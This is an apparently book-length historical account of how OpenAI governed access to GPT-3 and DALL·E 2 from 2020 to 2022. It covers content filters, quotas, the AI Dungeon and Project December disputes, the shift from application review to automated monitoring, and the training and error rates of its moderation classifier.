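The filter's caution led it to flag some harmless text. In *Other languages and unsafe completions*, Cosmin reported that it had flagged harmless text in Romanian. In *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names*, Osho had asked GPT-3 for nouns related to animals, and the filter labelled the result unsafe. The filter also gave each label a confidence score, expressed as the logarithm of a probability. Osho's software treated a label of 2, meaning unsafe, as reliable if it scored above −0.355, and the list of animals scored about −0.354. Both figures correspond to a probability of roughly 70 per cent, so the list barely exceeded the threshold. A higher threshold would have let the list through, along with some text that really was unsafe. We can't tell from two complaints how often the filter made mistakes,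 or how much harmful text it missed, which users had less reason to report.

The *quotas* limited how much text a customer could generate. On the review form, OpenAI asked customers what quota they needed and told them they would pay only for what they used. It charged about $60 for a million tokens from davinci, one of the GPT-3 models, and about $6 for a million from a cheaper model, curie. A million tokens is about four million characters, so $60 would buy more than 14,000 social media posts of 280 characters, leaving aside the cost of the prompts. The price alone would not have deterred a well-funded propagandist, but a quota could limit how much text such a customer produced before OpenAI noticed.

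Shevlane points out that quotas can also slow distillation, which requires a large number of answers from the model. According to Packt's guide, the approval process also helped OpenAI and its customers plan for the computing power that a new application would need.

### Microsoft's licence

On 22 September 2020, four days after OpenAI updated its description of the production review, Microsoft (2020) announced that it was licensing GPT-3 exclusively. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and OpenAI had trained the model on Microsoft's Azure computers. The licence let Microsoft use GPT-3 in its own products and services. OpenAI (2020) said that the deal would not affect existing or future users of the API.

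Ordinary customers still had to apply, submit their products for review and stay within their quotas, while Microsoft gained a second route to the same model. Neither company said in its announcement whether OpenAI would review Microsoft's products, or whether Microsoft would hold its own customers to the same rules. Microsoft may well have had suitable controls, but the public could not assume that OpenAI's procedure covered every use of GPT-3.

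The licence is also evidence about why OpenAI kept the weights private. Concern about misuse can explain why OpenAI did not publish them, and it is consistent with sharing the model with one large company that OpenAI knew well. But it does not explain why the licence was exclusive, since another company with equally good security and an equally strict review would have been no more dangerous a partner than Microsoft. Exclusivity makes more sense as something Microsoft wanted in return for its money.

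Microsoft nevertheless presented the deal as a way to democratise AI, by making the technology available to researchers, entrepreneurs and hobbyists. According to Shevlane, democratising a technology can mean either letting many people use it or giving them a collective say in how its developers design and deploy it. The API and Microsoft's products could bring GPT-3 to many people, but OpenAI and Microsoft still decided who could use it and on what terms.

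## Disputes with two GPT-3 customers, AI Dungeon and Project December, 2021

OpenAI held GPT-3 customers responsible for what their users did with the model. In 2021 it enforced this against two customers whose products let people write almost anything. Latitude, a start-up in Utah that ran the text adventure game AI Dungeon, accepted OpenAI's demands and lost the trust of many players. Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer who ran a chatbot service called Project December, refused them and lost access to GPT-3.

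### Players, Latitude and OpenAI

An AI Dungeon player types what a character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. Nick Walton, chief executive of the game's developer, Latitude, gave Utah Business the example of a player who gives a dragon a pastry and ends up opening a bakery with it. The game started on GPT-2 in December 2019. Latitude added GPT-3 in July 2020, about two months before OpenAI's website mentioned a review of customers' products.

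Each turn of the game then involved three parties:

| | Could see | Could control |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Their own stories, and those that other players published | What to type, which of the model's passages to keep, and whether to publish the story |
| Latitude | The stories stored in the game, and players' email addresses | The game's rules, filters and bans, and the examples used for fine-tuning |
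| OpenAI | The text that the game sent to GPT-3 | The model, the content policy, and Latitude's access |

OpenAI could read an objectionable passage but had no dealings with the player who had prompted it. It could refuse the request or cut off Latitude's access, which would take GPT-3 away from every AI Dungeon player, but only Latitude could ban an individual player.

At first OpenAI left Latitude largely alone. It required most customers to use its content filter but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). OpenAI also cited the game in its marketing as an example of what GPT-3 could do. Latitude's own controls were also light, and players could switch off its "safe mode". In February 2021 Walton told Utah Business that Latitude wanted to help players avoid content they disliked and did not intend to police their stories.

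### OpenAI's complaint and the hurried filter

In April 2021, OpenAI found through a new monitoring system that some players were getting the game to write sexual content involving children, and it asked Latitude to act immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Wired that some decisions about moderating content are difficult, "but not this one". AI Dungeon's later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, says that Latitude became aware in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and that it started the conversation with OpenAI. Both accounts may be true, but each company presents itself as the one that raised the problem.

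The problem was older than either account suggests. Wired found that players had been posting warnings about it since the game's first months, when the game still ran on GPT-2, and that Latitude had already banned some people for it. OpenAI could have learned of the problem from public forums before it gave Latitude a more powerful model without the usual filter.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI made a new rule or began to enforce an old one. Latitude says that OpenAI changed its content policy, while Utah Business reported that the stories already violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's changelog for its usage rules has no entry between 12 March and 4 August 2021, and records the first section on content in November, after both disputes. OpenAI may have given Latitude the rule privately. Either way, OpenAI certainly began demanding more of a customer it had previously exempted.

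Latitude agreed with the prohibition but objected to the deadline. It said it could either write its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which was too strict for an adventure game because it also blocked fantasy violence and sex between adults. Latitude had about 20 employees and believed that OpenAI might shut the game down. It chose to write its own filter. A short deadline is easy to defend for content of this kind, but OpenAI had had nine months to raise the matter, and Latitude had to produce a working filter in a hurry and explain the results to its players.

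Latitude switched the filter on as a test on 26 April without telling anyone. Players began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" and had to guess why. Latitude explained the test in a blog post the next day, after rumours about censorship had spread.

The filter worked poorly. It flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop", presumably because it took the number for a person's age. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said it had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after a swear word. In another of the player's stories, it blocked a mother from hugging her children goodbye before work. Walton said that these flags were errors. Other players posted screenshots of text that the filter should have caught but didn't.

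We can't estimate the filter's error rate from these examples, because they come from angry players who had no reason to post its correct decisions. But Latitude later wrote that false flags were so common that even players who understood the policy had difficulty writing stories. With more than 20,000 players a day, even a low error rate would interrupt many people.

### Private stories and the people who read them

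Many players were more upset about who would read their stories than about the filter. Latitude said that its staff reviewed flagged text to improve the filter, enforce the rules and comply with the law. The reviewer would stop reading if a flag was clearly wrong, but if it looked right, might go on to the player's other stories. Walton told Vice that this happened in "very few cases".

Players had treated the game as private, and often used it for things they wouldn't have shown anyone. At about the same time, a security researcher found a flaw that exposed every story in the game, and analysed a sample of 188,000. About 31 per cent contained words suggesting sexually explicit content. Some players had serious reasons for writing such stories. One told Vice that they used the game to work through their own experience of sexual abuse as a child, and compared the new policy, which was meant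 to protect victims of such abuse, to discovering a hidden camera in the bedroom.

Latitude says it needed people to moderate stories to comply with OpenAI's policy. Latitude is the only source for this claim, and it published its account after moving to another main supplier, when it had some interest in sharing the blame. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have enforced the policy without reading some of what players wrote. Latitude's first version banned players automatically, some of them by mistake. A human reviewer can correct such mistakes, but only by reading private text.

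Latitude sometimes banned players for passages the game had written. Members of the community had discovered unsafe material in the examples Latitude used for fine-tuning. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe data, so the game continued to add such content to stories unprompted. When a player and a model write a story together, a log of only the finished text is a poor basis for a ban because it doesn't show who wrote each passage.

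On 27 May, a month after the filter's launch, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from private AI Dungeon stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a company called Taskup, which Latitude had never used. OpenAI investigated and told Latitude that OpenAI's data-labeling vendor had been using Taskup, and that a single Taskup contractor was responsible. The contractor's job was to label text to help OpenAI better identify sexual content involving children.

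So a player's private story could pass from Latitude to OpenAI, then to a labelling vendor, then to Taskup and finally to one of Taskup's contractors. Latitude says that OpenAI shared the data without its knowledge or permission. If so, Latitude could not have warned its players. The contractor also claimed to have information that would identify a player. Latitude collected only email addresses, but believes that the player may have typed real names and places into a story. The contractor never published this information, and OpenAI stopped sending samples to the vendor.

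Latitude told its players about the leak late, and regrets it. Its lawyers had advised it to finish reporting to European data protection authorities first. OpenAI also had to approve all of Latitude's communications, which took longer than Latitude would have liked. The hosting arrangement had the odd effect of letting OpenAI, which had passed on the stories, delay the announcement to the players who had written them.

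The leak also complicates the argument for close monitoring. OpenAI had a good reason to want labelled examples, since better labels should mean that fewer harmless stories, such as those about laptops, are sent to moderators. But it could get them only by showing people's stories to strangers, and each additional company that handled the text made a leak more likely.

### The arrangement of August 2021

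Latitude's own filter did not satisfy OpenAI for long. In early May, an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology. This brought back the problem Latitude had tried to avoid, because OpenAI's filter stopped players from continuing stories that Latitude's rules allowed.

In mid-August the two companies agreed on a different approach, which Latitude announced in a post quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. OpenAI's filter would still check what players typed, but if the text triggered the filter, Latitude would send the request to its own AI models instead of blocking it. The main drawback for players was slower processing. Latitude also ended human moderation of players' stories that month.

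Rerouting made false flags much less annoying. A player whose innocent story tripped the filter now waited a little longer for the next passage, whereas before the game had stopped. OpenAI could therefore keep a cautious filter without driving away so many of Latitude's customers. In 2026, companies with far more capable models were again sending some risky requests to other models.

The effect of rerouting on genuinely abusive requests is less clear. It kept them away from GPT-3, which OpenAI could reasonably insist on. But the player still got an answer from another model, and whether the game would write the abusive content now depended on Latitude's own rules and filters. Latitude still prohibited sexual content involving children. In effect, each company became responsible for its own models, and OpenAI no longer had to decide what was acceptable in the whole game.

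### Project December and the borrowed credential

In 2020 Rohrer was experimenting with chatbots based on GPT-2 when one of his Twitter followers sent him a login for the GPT-3 beta. Jason Fagone's *The Jessica Simulation* (2021), a long article in the *San Francisco Chronicle*, reports that Rohrer wasn't supposed to have it. He used it to build a chat service, which he opened to the public. OpenAI had said in July 2020 that it had individually vetted the beta's users, but a vetted user could evidently pass a login to somebody else.

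Anyone could buy an account for $5 and talk to one of the built-in characters, such as Samantha, a friendly companion. Users could also make their own by writing a one-paragraph description and an example of something the character might say. Rohrer's software gave both to the model along with the conversation. Each chatbot lasted until it had used up its credits, and GPT-3 used them six times as fast as GPT-2. The credits limited the length of conversations, but Rohrer had introduced them to cover his computing bill, not for safety.

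In OpenAI's terms, this was a very open-ended application, since users could write any description for the model to follow. Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, used it to imitate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died eight years earlier. He gave the service some of her old messages and a paragraph about her, and the first conversation lasted ten hours. Rohrer had not foreseen this use, and a reviewer who had tried Samantha before the launch probably wouldn't have either.

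Fagone's article brought in many new users, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for a larger quota. This seems to be how OpenAI came to examine the service, after about a year. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, later wrote that OpenAI had allowed Project December to go live and then terminated it. Rohrer gave an account that is less flattering to himself and more believable, telling the technology podcast DevNews that he had managed it only by "flying under OpenAI's radar".

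### Three conditions and a refusal

OpenAI wrote to Rohrer that his product broke its guidelines in "numerous ways", but that some users had found it valuable and OpenAI would work with him to make it comply. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Rohrer had to stop users from creating their own chatbots, add a filter for sensitive topics, and monitor conversations for toxic language.

OpenAI did not make anyone available to Fagone, so the main sources for its reasons are this email and Rohrer. He told DevNews that OpenAI feared users would act on a chatbot's advice. For example, a depressed person might ask whether to kill themselves and be told to go ahead, or an undecided voter might ask whom to vote for. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) adds that OpenAI was worried about people making racist or overtly sexual characters.

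Rohrer thought it was none of his business what consenting adults typed to a machine. He considered recording and flagging their conversations a gross violation of privacy, and told The Register, a technology news site, that talking to a chatbot is "the most private conversation you can have" because no other person is involved. He also doubted that the filter could work. He argued that a program has to understand language thoroughly to decide whether a sentence is safe, and that only GPT-3, the program OpenAI was worried about, came close to doing so.

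AI Dungeon's trouble with the laptop gives this last argument some support. But a filter can be useful without understanding everything, particularly if it targets something as specific as talk of suicide. Rohrer's appeal to consenting adults is also weakest in that case, because a lonely person may agree to talk to a chatbot without being in a good state to judge its advice. He has a better case for calling the voting example silly, since people take bad political advice from all sorts of sources.

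OpenAI's first condition would have damaged the service most. Without custom characters there could have been no Jessica, and Barbeau said the conversations had helped him with his grief. He also had a history of anxiety and depression, so OpenAI could have cited him as the kind of user it was worried about. His good experience does not show whether such a service is safe for other bereaved people.

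The third condition raised a different issue, which was privacy. Rohrer could decline to monitor conversations himself, but he could not keep them private from OpenAI, because every message to a GPT-3 chatbot went through OpenAI's servers. Gadgets 360 (2021) reproduces a tweet of 11 September in which he accused OpenAI of searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any account that matched. OpenAI did not confirm this, though it was able to search the prompts and close accounts.

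Rohrer refused the conditions. On 1 September he posted an email from OpenAI, which he called Samantha's "death sentence", and told the chatbot that the company would shut it down at ten the next morning. By the time he tweeted on 11 September, he could no longer talk to Samantha himself.

A day is very little time to shut down a service, even after an earlier warning, and users who had done nothing wrong lost access too. Jessica's sister Amanda had asked what would happen if the AI became unavailable and a mourner had to grieve for the same person again. Rohrer's credit system already made every chatbot expire, but before the shutdown users could start a new one.

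### Where the customers went

Neither dispute stopped people from using language models for the same purposes elsewhere. Within days of Latitude's announcement in April, more than 6,000 people had joined the chat server of NovelAI, a new competitor that promised not to repeat Latitude's mistakes. It planned to use GPT-Neo, an openly available model that OpenAI did not control. NovelAI had not yet released a test version, so the number is better evidence of anger with Latitude than of lost sales.

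Rohrer had already connected Project December to another openly available model, GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI, before OpenAI cut him off. Futurism reports that Samantha continued for a while on weaker and less convincing models until Rohrer ended her. He evidently didn't consider them good enough for Samantha, so losing GPT-3 did matter even though he had a replacement.

A model weaker than GPT-3 may be good enough to write abusive stories. Players had complained about sexual content involving children when AI Dungeon still ran on GPT-2. Keeping its own model from producing such content was reason enough for OpenAI's rule, but by 2021 OpenAI could not expect the rule to make the content unavailable.

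Latitude left more gradually. It changed its main AI supplier, demanded stricter data protection from its new suppliers, and rebuilt the game so it no longer depended on a single company. It also reversed its policy on private stories. According to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, Latitude never moderates unpublished single-player stories and does not flag, suspend or ban anyone for them. Instead, it limits what the models will write.

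## From reviewing applications to monitoring use, 2021–2022

In early 2021, OpenAI reviewed every product built on GPT-3 before it went live. By the end of 2022, it had dropped these reviews and relied on monitoring instead. Software checked the text passing through its servers, and staff investigated suspicious cases. Developers could release products much faster, but OpenAI would discover most harmful products only after people had started using them.

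### Too much text to read

By 25 March 2021, nine months after the API's launch, GPT-3 was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day for more than 300 applications, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). That is about 15 million words a day per application. The true average was probably lower, because some of the text must have gone to developers who were still experimenting.

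A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 words in an eight-hour day. OpenAI would have needed 125 such readers to cover GPT-3's output for the average application, and about 37,500 in total. They would have read only that output, not the prompts, which often show whether a passage is part of a novel or a threat to a real person.

The applications were much easier to handle. Three hundred approvals in nine months is little more than one a day, even if refusals and repeat applications added to the work. But the reviewers judged a product before the public used it, mainly from a form and some short videos. For some products this was probably enough. Viable used GPT-3 to summarise feedback from a company's customers, and its output was unlikely to surprise anyone. Fable Studio, however, used GPT-3 to let people talk to a fictional character, and reviewers could not predict what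 users would say to her.

OpenAI already had other controls. It required safety measures such as rate limits and user verification, watched for signs of misuse, and tested applications for weaknesses by attacking them.

### The end of the waiting list

From 18 November 2021, developers in supported countries could sign up and start using the API immediately. OpenAI (2021) said that "progress with safeguards" had made this possible, listing a series of models that followed instructions better, a function designed to answer questions more truthfully, and the free content filter. It also said that it could review applications before they went live and monitor for misuse.

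Not all of these improvements protect against misuse. A model that follows instructions better is also more useful to spammers, unless it has been trained to refuse their requests. The filter and the monitoring were more relevant, because anyone could now generate harmful text in the Playground without launching a product. A few months later, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation for the decision, saying it had become more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

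OpenAI announced new content rules on the same day. It prohibited adult content, among other categories, because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, and said it intended to allow some acceptable uses as the system improved. Prohibiting a whole category is a reasonable way to handle a risk that a developer can't yet measure, but it also blocks harmless uses, such as writing a romance with adult content.

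The waiting list certainly delayed some willing customers, since tens of thousands of people had applied in the first few months. Bakz Awan, who made YouTube videos about GPT-3, said in Voicebot's *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* that OpenAI had "intentionally stunted growth by withholding it", and thought the company deserved praise for this. He was an outside observer and offered no figures.

### How the review of applications ended

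Reviews before launch continued for almost another year. According to the changelog in OpenAI's usage policies, from 25 October 2022 developers still had to submit applications but no longer had to wait for approval. On the registration form, OpenAI asked for a description of about two sentences and a short screen recording. Developers also had to send identifiers for their end users with the traffic. These could help OpenAI tell one abusive user apart from the product's other users, whereas in the dispute over AI Dungeon it could threaten action only against the whole game.

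The registration requirement lasted two weeks. On 9 November, OpenAI replaced it with "a combination of automated and manual methods" for finding violations. In a notice quoted on its developer forum, in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, OpenAI said it believed the change would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less trouble. It did not publish a comparison of the two approaches.

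Many people heard about the change only in March 2023, when OpenAI announced it again while launching an API for the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* attributes the removal of pre-launch review to better automated monitoring. In an email quoted in TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a spokesperson said OpenAI had also removed the review because it had approved "the overwhelming majority" of applications anyway.

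A high approval rate is weaker evidence against the reviews than it seems, because developers knew the rules and designed their products to pass. Others presumably never applied because OpenAI had already told them that their idea was unacceptable. And because OpenAI gave feedback with its refusals, an eventual approval might follow a real improvement. The approval rate does suggest that the reviewers spent much of their time on harmless products. TechCrunch also noted that OpenAI had a commercial reason for the change, as it was under growing pressure to make a profit after Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment and an automated system would let it accept more customers.

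### What OpenAI found in its traffic

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published on 3 March 2022, is the best public account of what the company learned from the first two years. OpenAI had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. It had designed its guidelines and detection systems mainly for the dangers it expected, such as misleading political text from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, its code-writing model. It found a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

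With GPT-3, OpenAI's staff could see the requests and stop the people making them. This was a considerable improvement on searching online forums for hints of misuse, as they had done with GPT-2. The comparison isn't perfect, because GPT-3 was a better model and may have attracted more misuse.

The number is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not define "actor", which could mean a company, an account holder or one user of somebody else's product. It also did not report how many cases it had investigated, how long the misuse had lasted, or how much harm the actors had done before OpenAI stopped them. It was looking into sharing statistics on safety incidents later that year.

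The cases OpenAI caught also don't show that disinformation was rare. Monitoring is better at finding sellers of dubious pills, who have to mention the pills, than propagandists, who can ask for an ordinary-looking political comment and post it under a false name. The misuse OpenAI missed may therefore not resemble what it caught. The known cases do show that OpenAI's original list of dangers was too short. OpenAI admitted that it had taken longer to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

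### The pilot on length limits

OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's output because it worried about long misleading articles, which people in earlier influence operations had written by hand. It then let a few customers generate longer text in a pilot study. The limits turned out to have "little effect on policy violations". OpenAI came to think that short texts, such as comments that make a misleading story look popular, might be more dangerous.

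Few developers have tested one of their own restrictions and then published an unfavourable result. OpenAI did, but only in a footnote, which leaves out the number of customers, the dates, the lengths compared and the rate of violations under either rule. OpenAI also didn't explain how it chose the customers or detected violations.

These details matter because the result has several possible explanations. If OpenAI chose customers it trusted, there may have been almost no violations with or without the limit. If there were few customers, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A limit might also reduce harm without reducing violations, if people broke the rules just as often but produced less text each time. The finding is a good reason to doubt that length limits did much, but it does not show that they were useless for every product.

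It does fit with how the limits worked. A user could often divide a long text into several requests, and a propagandist who wants 500 short comments doesn't need long output. OpenAI's refusal to allow tools for writing tweets and Instagram posts, which it had clarified a year earlier, targeted this risk more directly. In January 2022, OpenAI simplified its rules on copywriting and article writing. The pilot may have contributed to this, but OpenAI did not connect the two.

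### Training a filter on customers' text

OpenAI also found that academic tests of language models often didn't reflect the misuse it saw in practice, and it built its own classifiers. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting filter, a small GPT model that produces scores instead of text. Five of its eight scores cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover the most serious forms of the first three: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence.

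The main difficulty in training it was that most of this content is rare. In a random sample of customers' traffic, only 3.4 per cent of texts fell into any undesired category, and only 0.09 per cent involved self-harm. People labelling random texts would have spent nearly all their time on harmless ones. OpenAI's researchers therefore used active learning, in which the current version of the filter helps choose the texts that people label next:

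1. Software takes a large random sample of customers' traffic and masks possible personal information.
2. The current filter scores every text in the sample.
3. The researchers select some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the filter is least certain.
4. People label the selected texts, and the researchers train a new version of the filter on them.

In an experiment, the researchers repeated this process three times, choosing about 2,000 texts from 500,000 each time. About 40 per cent of these texts were undesired, more than ten times the share in the random sample. For categories with too few examples, they also had GPT-3 write some. They might prompt it for a forum post about a teenager who had cut herself, with spelling mistakes included.

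Markov and colleagues measured the filter with a score that combines precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and recall (the share of undesired texts it flags). The score covers every threshold for flagging a text, and a perfect filter would get 1. On a test set labelled with OpenAI's own categories, the filter scored 0.97 for sexual content, 0.80 for hate and 0.74 for violence. Perspective, an existing tool from Jigsaw, scored 0.87, 0.69 and 0.52, though its definition of sexual content was only roughly comparable to OpenAI's. On a set of toxic comments from Jigsaw, Perspective scored 0.98 and OpenAI's filter 0.93. Each filter had an advantage on texts labelled by its own maker's definitions, so these results don't show which was better in general.

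Training on customers' text greatly improved the filter. When the researchers trained it only on public data, it scored 0.06 for self-harm on real traffic. Adding 69,000 specially written examples raised the score to just 0.09, but adding 60,000 labelled texts from customers as well raised it to 0.62. This is an advantage of hosting, because a developer that has published its weights doesn't see what people ask the model to write and has to train a filter on other data.

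The privacy problem is the same as in the AI Dungeon case, where one of OpenAI's labelling contractors leaked players' stories. Markov and colleagues say that OpenAI obtained consent from every customer whose data it used, and that customers could opt out. But a customer is usually a company whose own users may never have heard of the arrangement. From March 2023, OpenAI stopped using API data to improve its services unless the customer opted in, and kept that data for 30 days by default.

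The filter also had weaknesses. An early version labelled the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The researchers reduced this problem by adding pairs of sentences that applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object such as a black blanket, but they could not eliminate it. Unusual spacing or misspelling could hide a word from the filter. Only about 5 per cent of the training texts were in languages other than English, and OpenAI had not rigorously tested the filter in those languages.

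OpenAI released its moderation tool to developers on 10 August 2022 as the Moderation endpoint, a service that an application can call to check a text. It was free for text generated through OpenAI's API, but OpenAI did not support its use on other traffic (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling*). The service checked for sexual, hateful and violent content and for self-harm. It might therefore have caught the racist role-play that OpenAI had found earlier, but its categories did not cover spam for medical products. To catch spammers, a developer has to look at what an account does over time, because a single spam advertisement looks much like a legitimate one.

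### Why most flags can be wrong

When abuse is rare, even an accurate filter can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose customers send 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1 per cent are abusive. The filter catches 95 per cent of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. These numbers are invented and are not OpenAI's results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
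| Abusive | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Not abusive | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or about 9 per cent, are correct. The filter rarely flags a harmless request, but there are 999 times as many harmless requests as abusive ones. If the same filter were used to detect something as common as the undesired texts in OpenAI's sample (3.4 per cent), about 77 per cent of its flags would be correct.

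Whether 9 per cent is good enough depends on what the developer does with flagged requests. If it bans every flagged user automatically, it will punish about ten innocent people for each guilty one. If it only shows flagged users a warning, most of them will just be annoyed. If someone spends a minute reading each flagged request, the work still takes about 180 hours, but reading all million requests would take more than 16,000 hours, so the filter removes almost 99 per cent of the work.

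The developer could raise the threshold but would then miss more abuse. Looking at accounts as well as individual requests usually works better. Someone who sends 100 harmless requests can expect about one false flag, while someone who sends 100 abusive ones can expect about 95 flags. A reviewer who starts with the most frequently flagged accounts will therefore waste much less time.

This works less well if the false flags fall repeatedly on the same people. AI Dungeon's hurried filter kept interrupting players whose innocent stories mentioned a number or a child. The sentence "I will kill you" counts as violence in OpenAI's categories, though Markov and colleagues acknowledge that it may be acceptable in fiction. A crime novelist could easily collect more flags than someone who sends a single real threat. Only a person who reads the text, or a filter that takes account of the whole story,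 is likely to distinguish the two.

### Principles from three developers

On 2 June 2022, OpenAI published a set of principles with Cohere and AI21 Labs, which also sold access to language models. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) asks providers to prohibit misuse, reduce unintentional harm and work with people outside the company. It says providers should publish their rules, build systems to enforce them, evaluate their models and document known weaknesses. They should also disclose what they learn about misuse and require their labelling contractors to provide decent working conditions.

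The principles leave the choice of controls to each company. Enforcement "may include" rate limits, content filtering, approval of applications or monitoring, so OpenAI could abandon approval five months later without contradicting them. The principles set no thresholds or deadlines and provide no way to check whether anyone complies. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft welcomed the document, and stricter commitments would have made their support harder to win. Percy Liang, who directed a Stanford research centre on such models, also welcomed it, but he wanted more people from universities, industry and civil society to help develop detailed principles and drew attention to the legitimacy of the process.

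Individual companies' rules could be much more specific. AI21 Labs' *Usage Guidelines* prohibited customers from automatically posting generated text on any public site where more than 100 people might see it. They also required that the first person to read the text not be led to believe a human wrote it. Customers can apply rules like these without guessing what the provider means by harm. AI21 would still find them hard to enforce, since it could see the text leaving its servers but not where the customer posted it.

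### ChatGPT and the rule on open-ended chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three weeks after it stopped requiring developers to register their applications. Anyone in a supported country could talk to it for free about almost anything. Customers who wanted to build this kind of product on GPT-3 had met considerable resistance, as the complaints in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* show.

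There were some good reasons for treating ChatGPT differently. OpenAI had trained it with human feedback to refuse inappropriate requests, whereas the original GPT-3 would continue almost any text. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) attributed "substantial reductions" in harmful and untruthful output to this training. The company also used the Moderation endpoint to warn users or block unsafe content. Because it ran the product itself, it could change the interface or suspend a user without going through another company.

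But these measures did not remove the dangers that customers had heard about. People could still become attached to ChatGPT or ask it for medical and legal advice, and OpenAI warned in the same post that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but incorrect answers. OpenAI also expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. It asked users to report problems and offered API credits worth up to $500 as prizes for feedback. A customer who proposed in 2021 to launch an open-ended chatbot and learn about its faults from the public would probably not have passed the review.

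The difference in treatment did not last long. In October OpenAI had already moved its rules for customers to what it called an "outcomes-based approach". The following March, it presented Snapchat's My AI, a customisable chatbot built on its API, as an example of what developers could do. OpenAI had evidently become more willing to accept the risks of open-ended conversation in customers' products as well as its own. We can't tell from this whether the original restrictions were too cautious, because the models, the filters and OpenAI's commercial position had all changed in the meantime.

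### Where approval came back

A later version of OpenAI's filter, described in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, also accepts images and is more accurate in languages other than English. In its current documentation, OpenAI suggests that developers use the results to block content, send a request for review or intervene with accounts that submit flagged material. Developers still largely choose among these responses themselves, much as they did with the first content filter.

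OpenAI has returned to approval in advance for some customers. An update to its usage policies dated 21 October 2026 requires prior review, starting 20 November, of services that give third parties direct access to its models. This requirement does not cover applications that only use a model to power their own features. National security and law enforcement uses also need approval.

The rule for intermediaries addresses a gap in monitoring. When thousands of people reach a model through one company's account, OpenAI can read their requests but may not know who sent them or whether it has banned any of the senders. OpenAI has to rely on the intermediary to know its own customers, and can check before any requests arrive whether the intermediary does so.

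## Image generators and waiting lists, 2022

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, a model that makes images from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022 (Kahn, 2022, *Move over, Photoshop*). At first only a few hundred people could use it. Over the following months, OpenAI admitted people from a waiting list and relaxed several of its rules, while competitors released image generators with fewer restrictions. By the end of September, anyone could sign up and start using DALL·E 2 immediately.

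### From 200 users to 1.5 million

In February, before announcing DALL·E 2, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in it. One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI did so, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). Vox counted about 400 users, including OpenAI employees and board members. OpenAI's history of the release (2022) gives a figure of 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, which probably leaves out the staff. Users could generate images only for non-commercial purposes. This was more cautious than the GPT-3 beta, in which companies were already building products while scholars were still testing the model for bias.

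On 18 May, Joanne Jang, the product manager for DALL·E, announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list. At that rate, admitting a million people would have taken 19 years. Two months later, OpenAI said in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people "over the coming weeks". If it had kept to 1,000 a week until then, it would have added about 9,000 users since Jang's post, though the true number may have been higher because she had hoped to speed up. OpenAI had also picked many of the early users by hand, so their behaviour was a poor guide to how a million new users would behave.

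The waiting list also protected OpenAI's servers. The US broadcaster NPR reported in *Surreal or too real?* (2022) that company officials worried the servers would "melt down" if too many people used DALL·E 2 at once. During the preview, each user could make only 50 images a day. In July OpenAI began to charge. Users got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15. Each credit paid for one request, which usually returned four images.

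OpenAI removed the waiting list for DALL·E 2 on 28 September, as it had done for GPT-3 the previous November. At that point, DALL·E 2 had more than 1.5 million users, who made over two million images a day. Both figures had roughly doubled by 3 November, when OpenAI opened the model to developers through an API (*DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022).

### Filters before and after training

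OpenAI's earliest control on DALL·E 2 was to filter its training data, which consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. The company used classifiers to remove images with graphic violence or sexual content. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company preferred to remove too much, because teaching the model more later would be much easier than making it forget something. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the data, and most of those images didn't violate OpenAI's content policy.

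To check whether filtering the training data worked, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it. This is better evidence than most of the early cases offer, because the two models differed only in the filtering.

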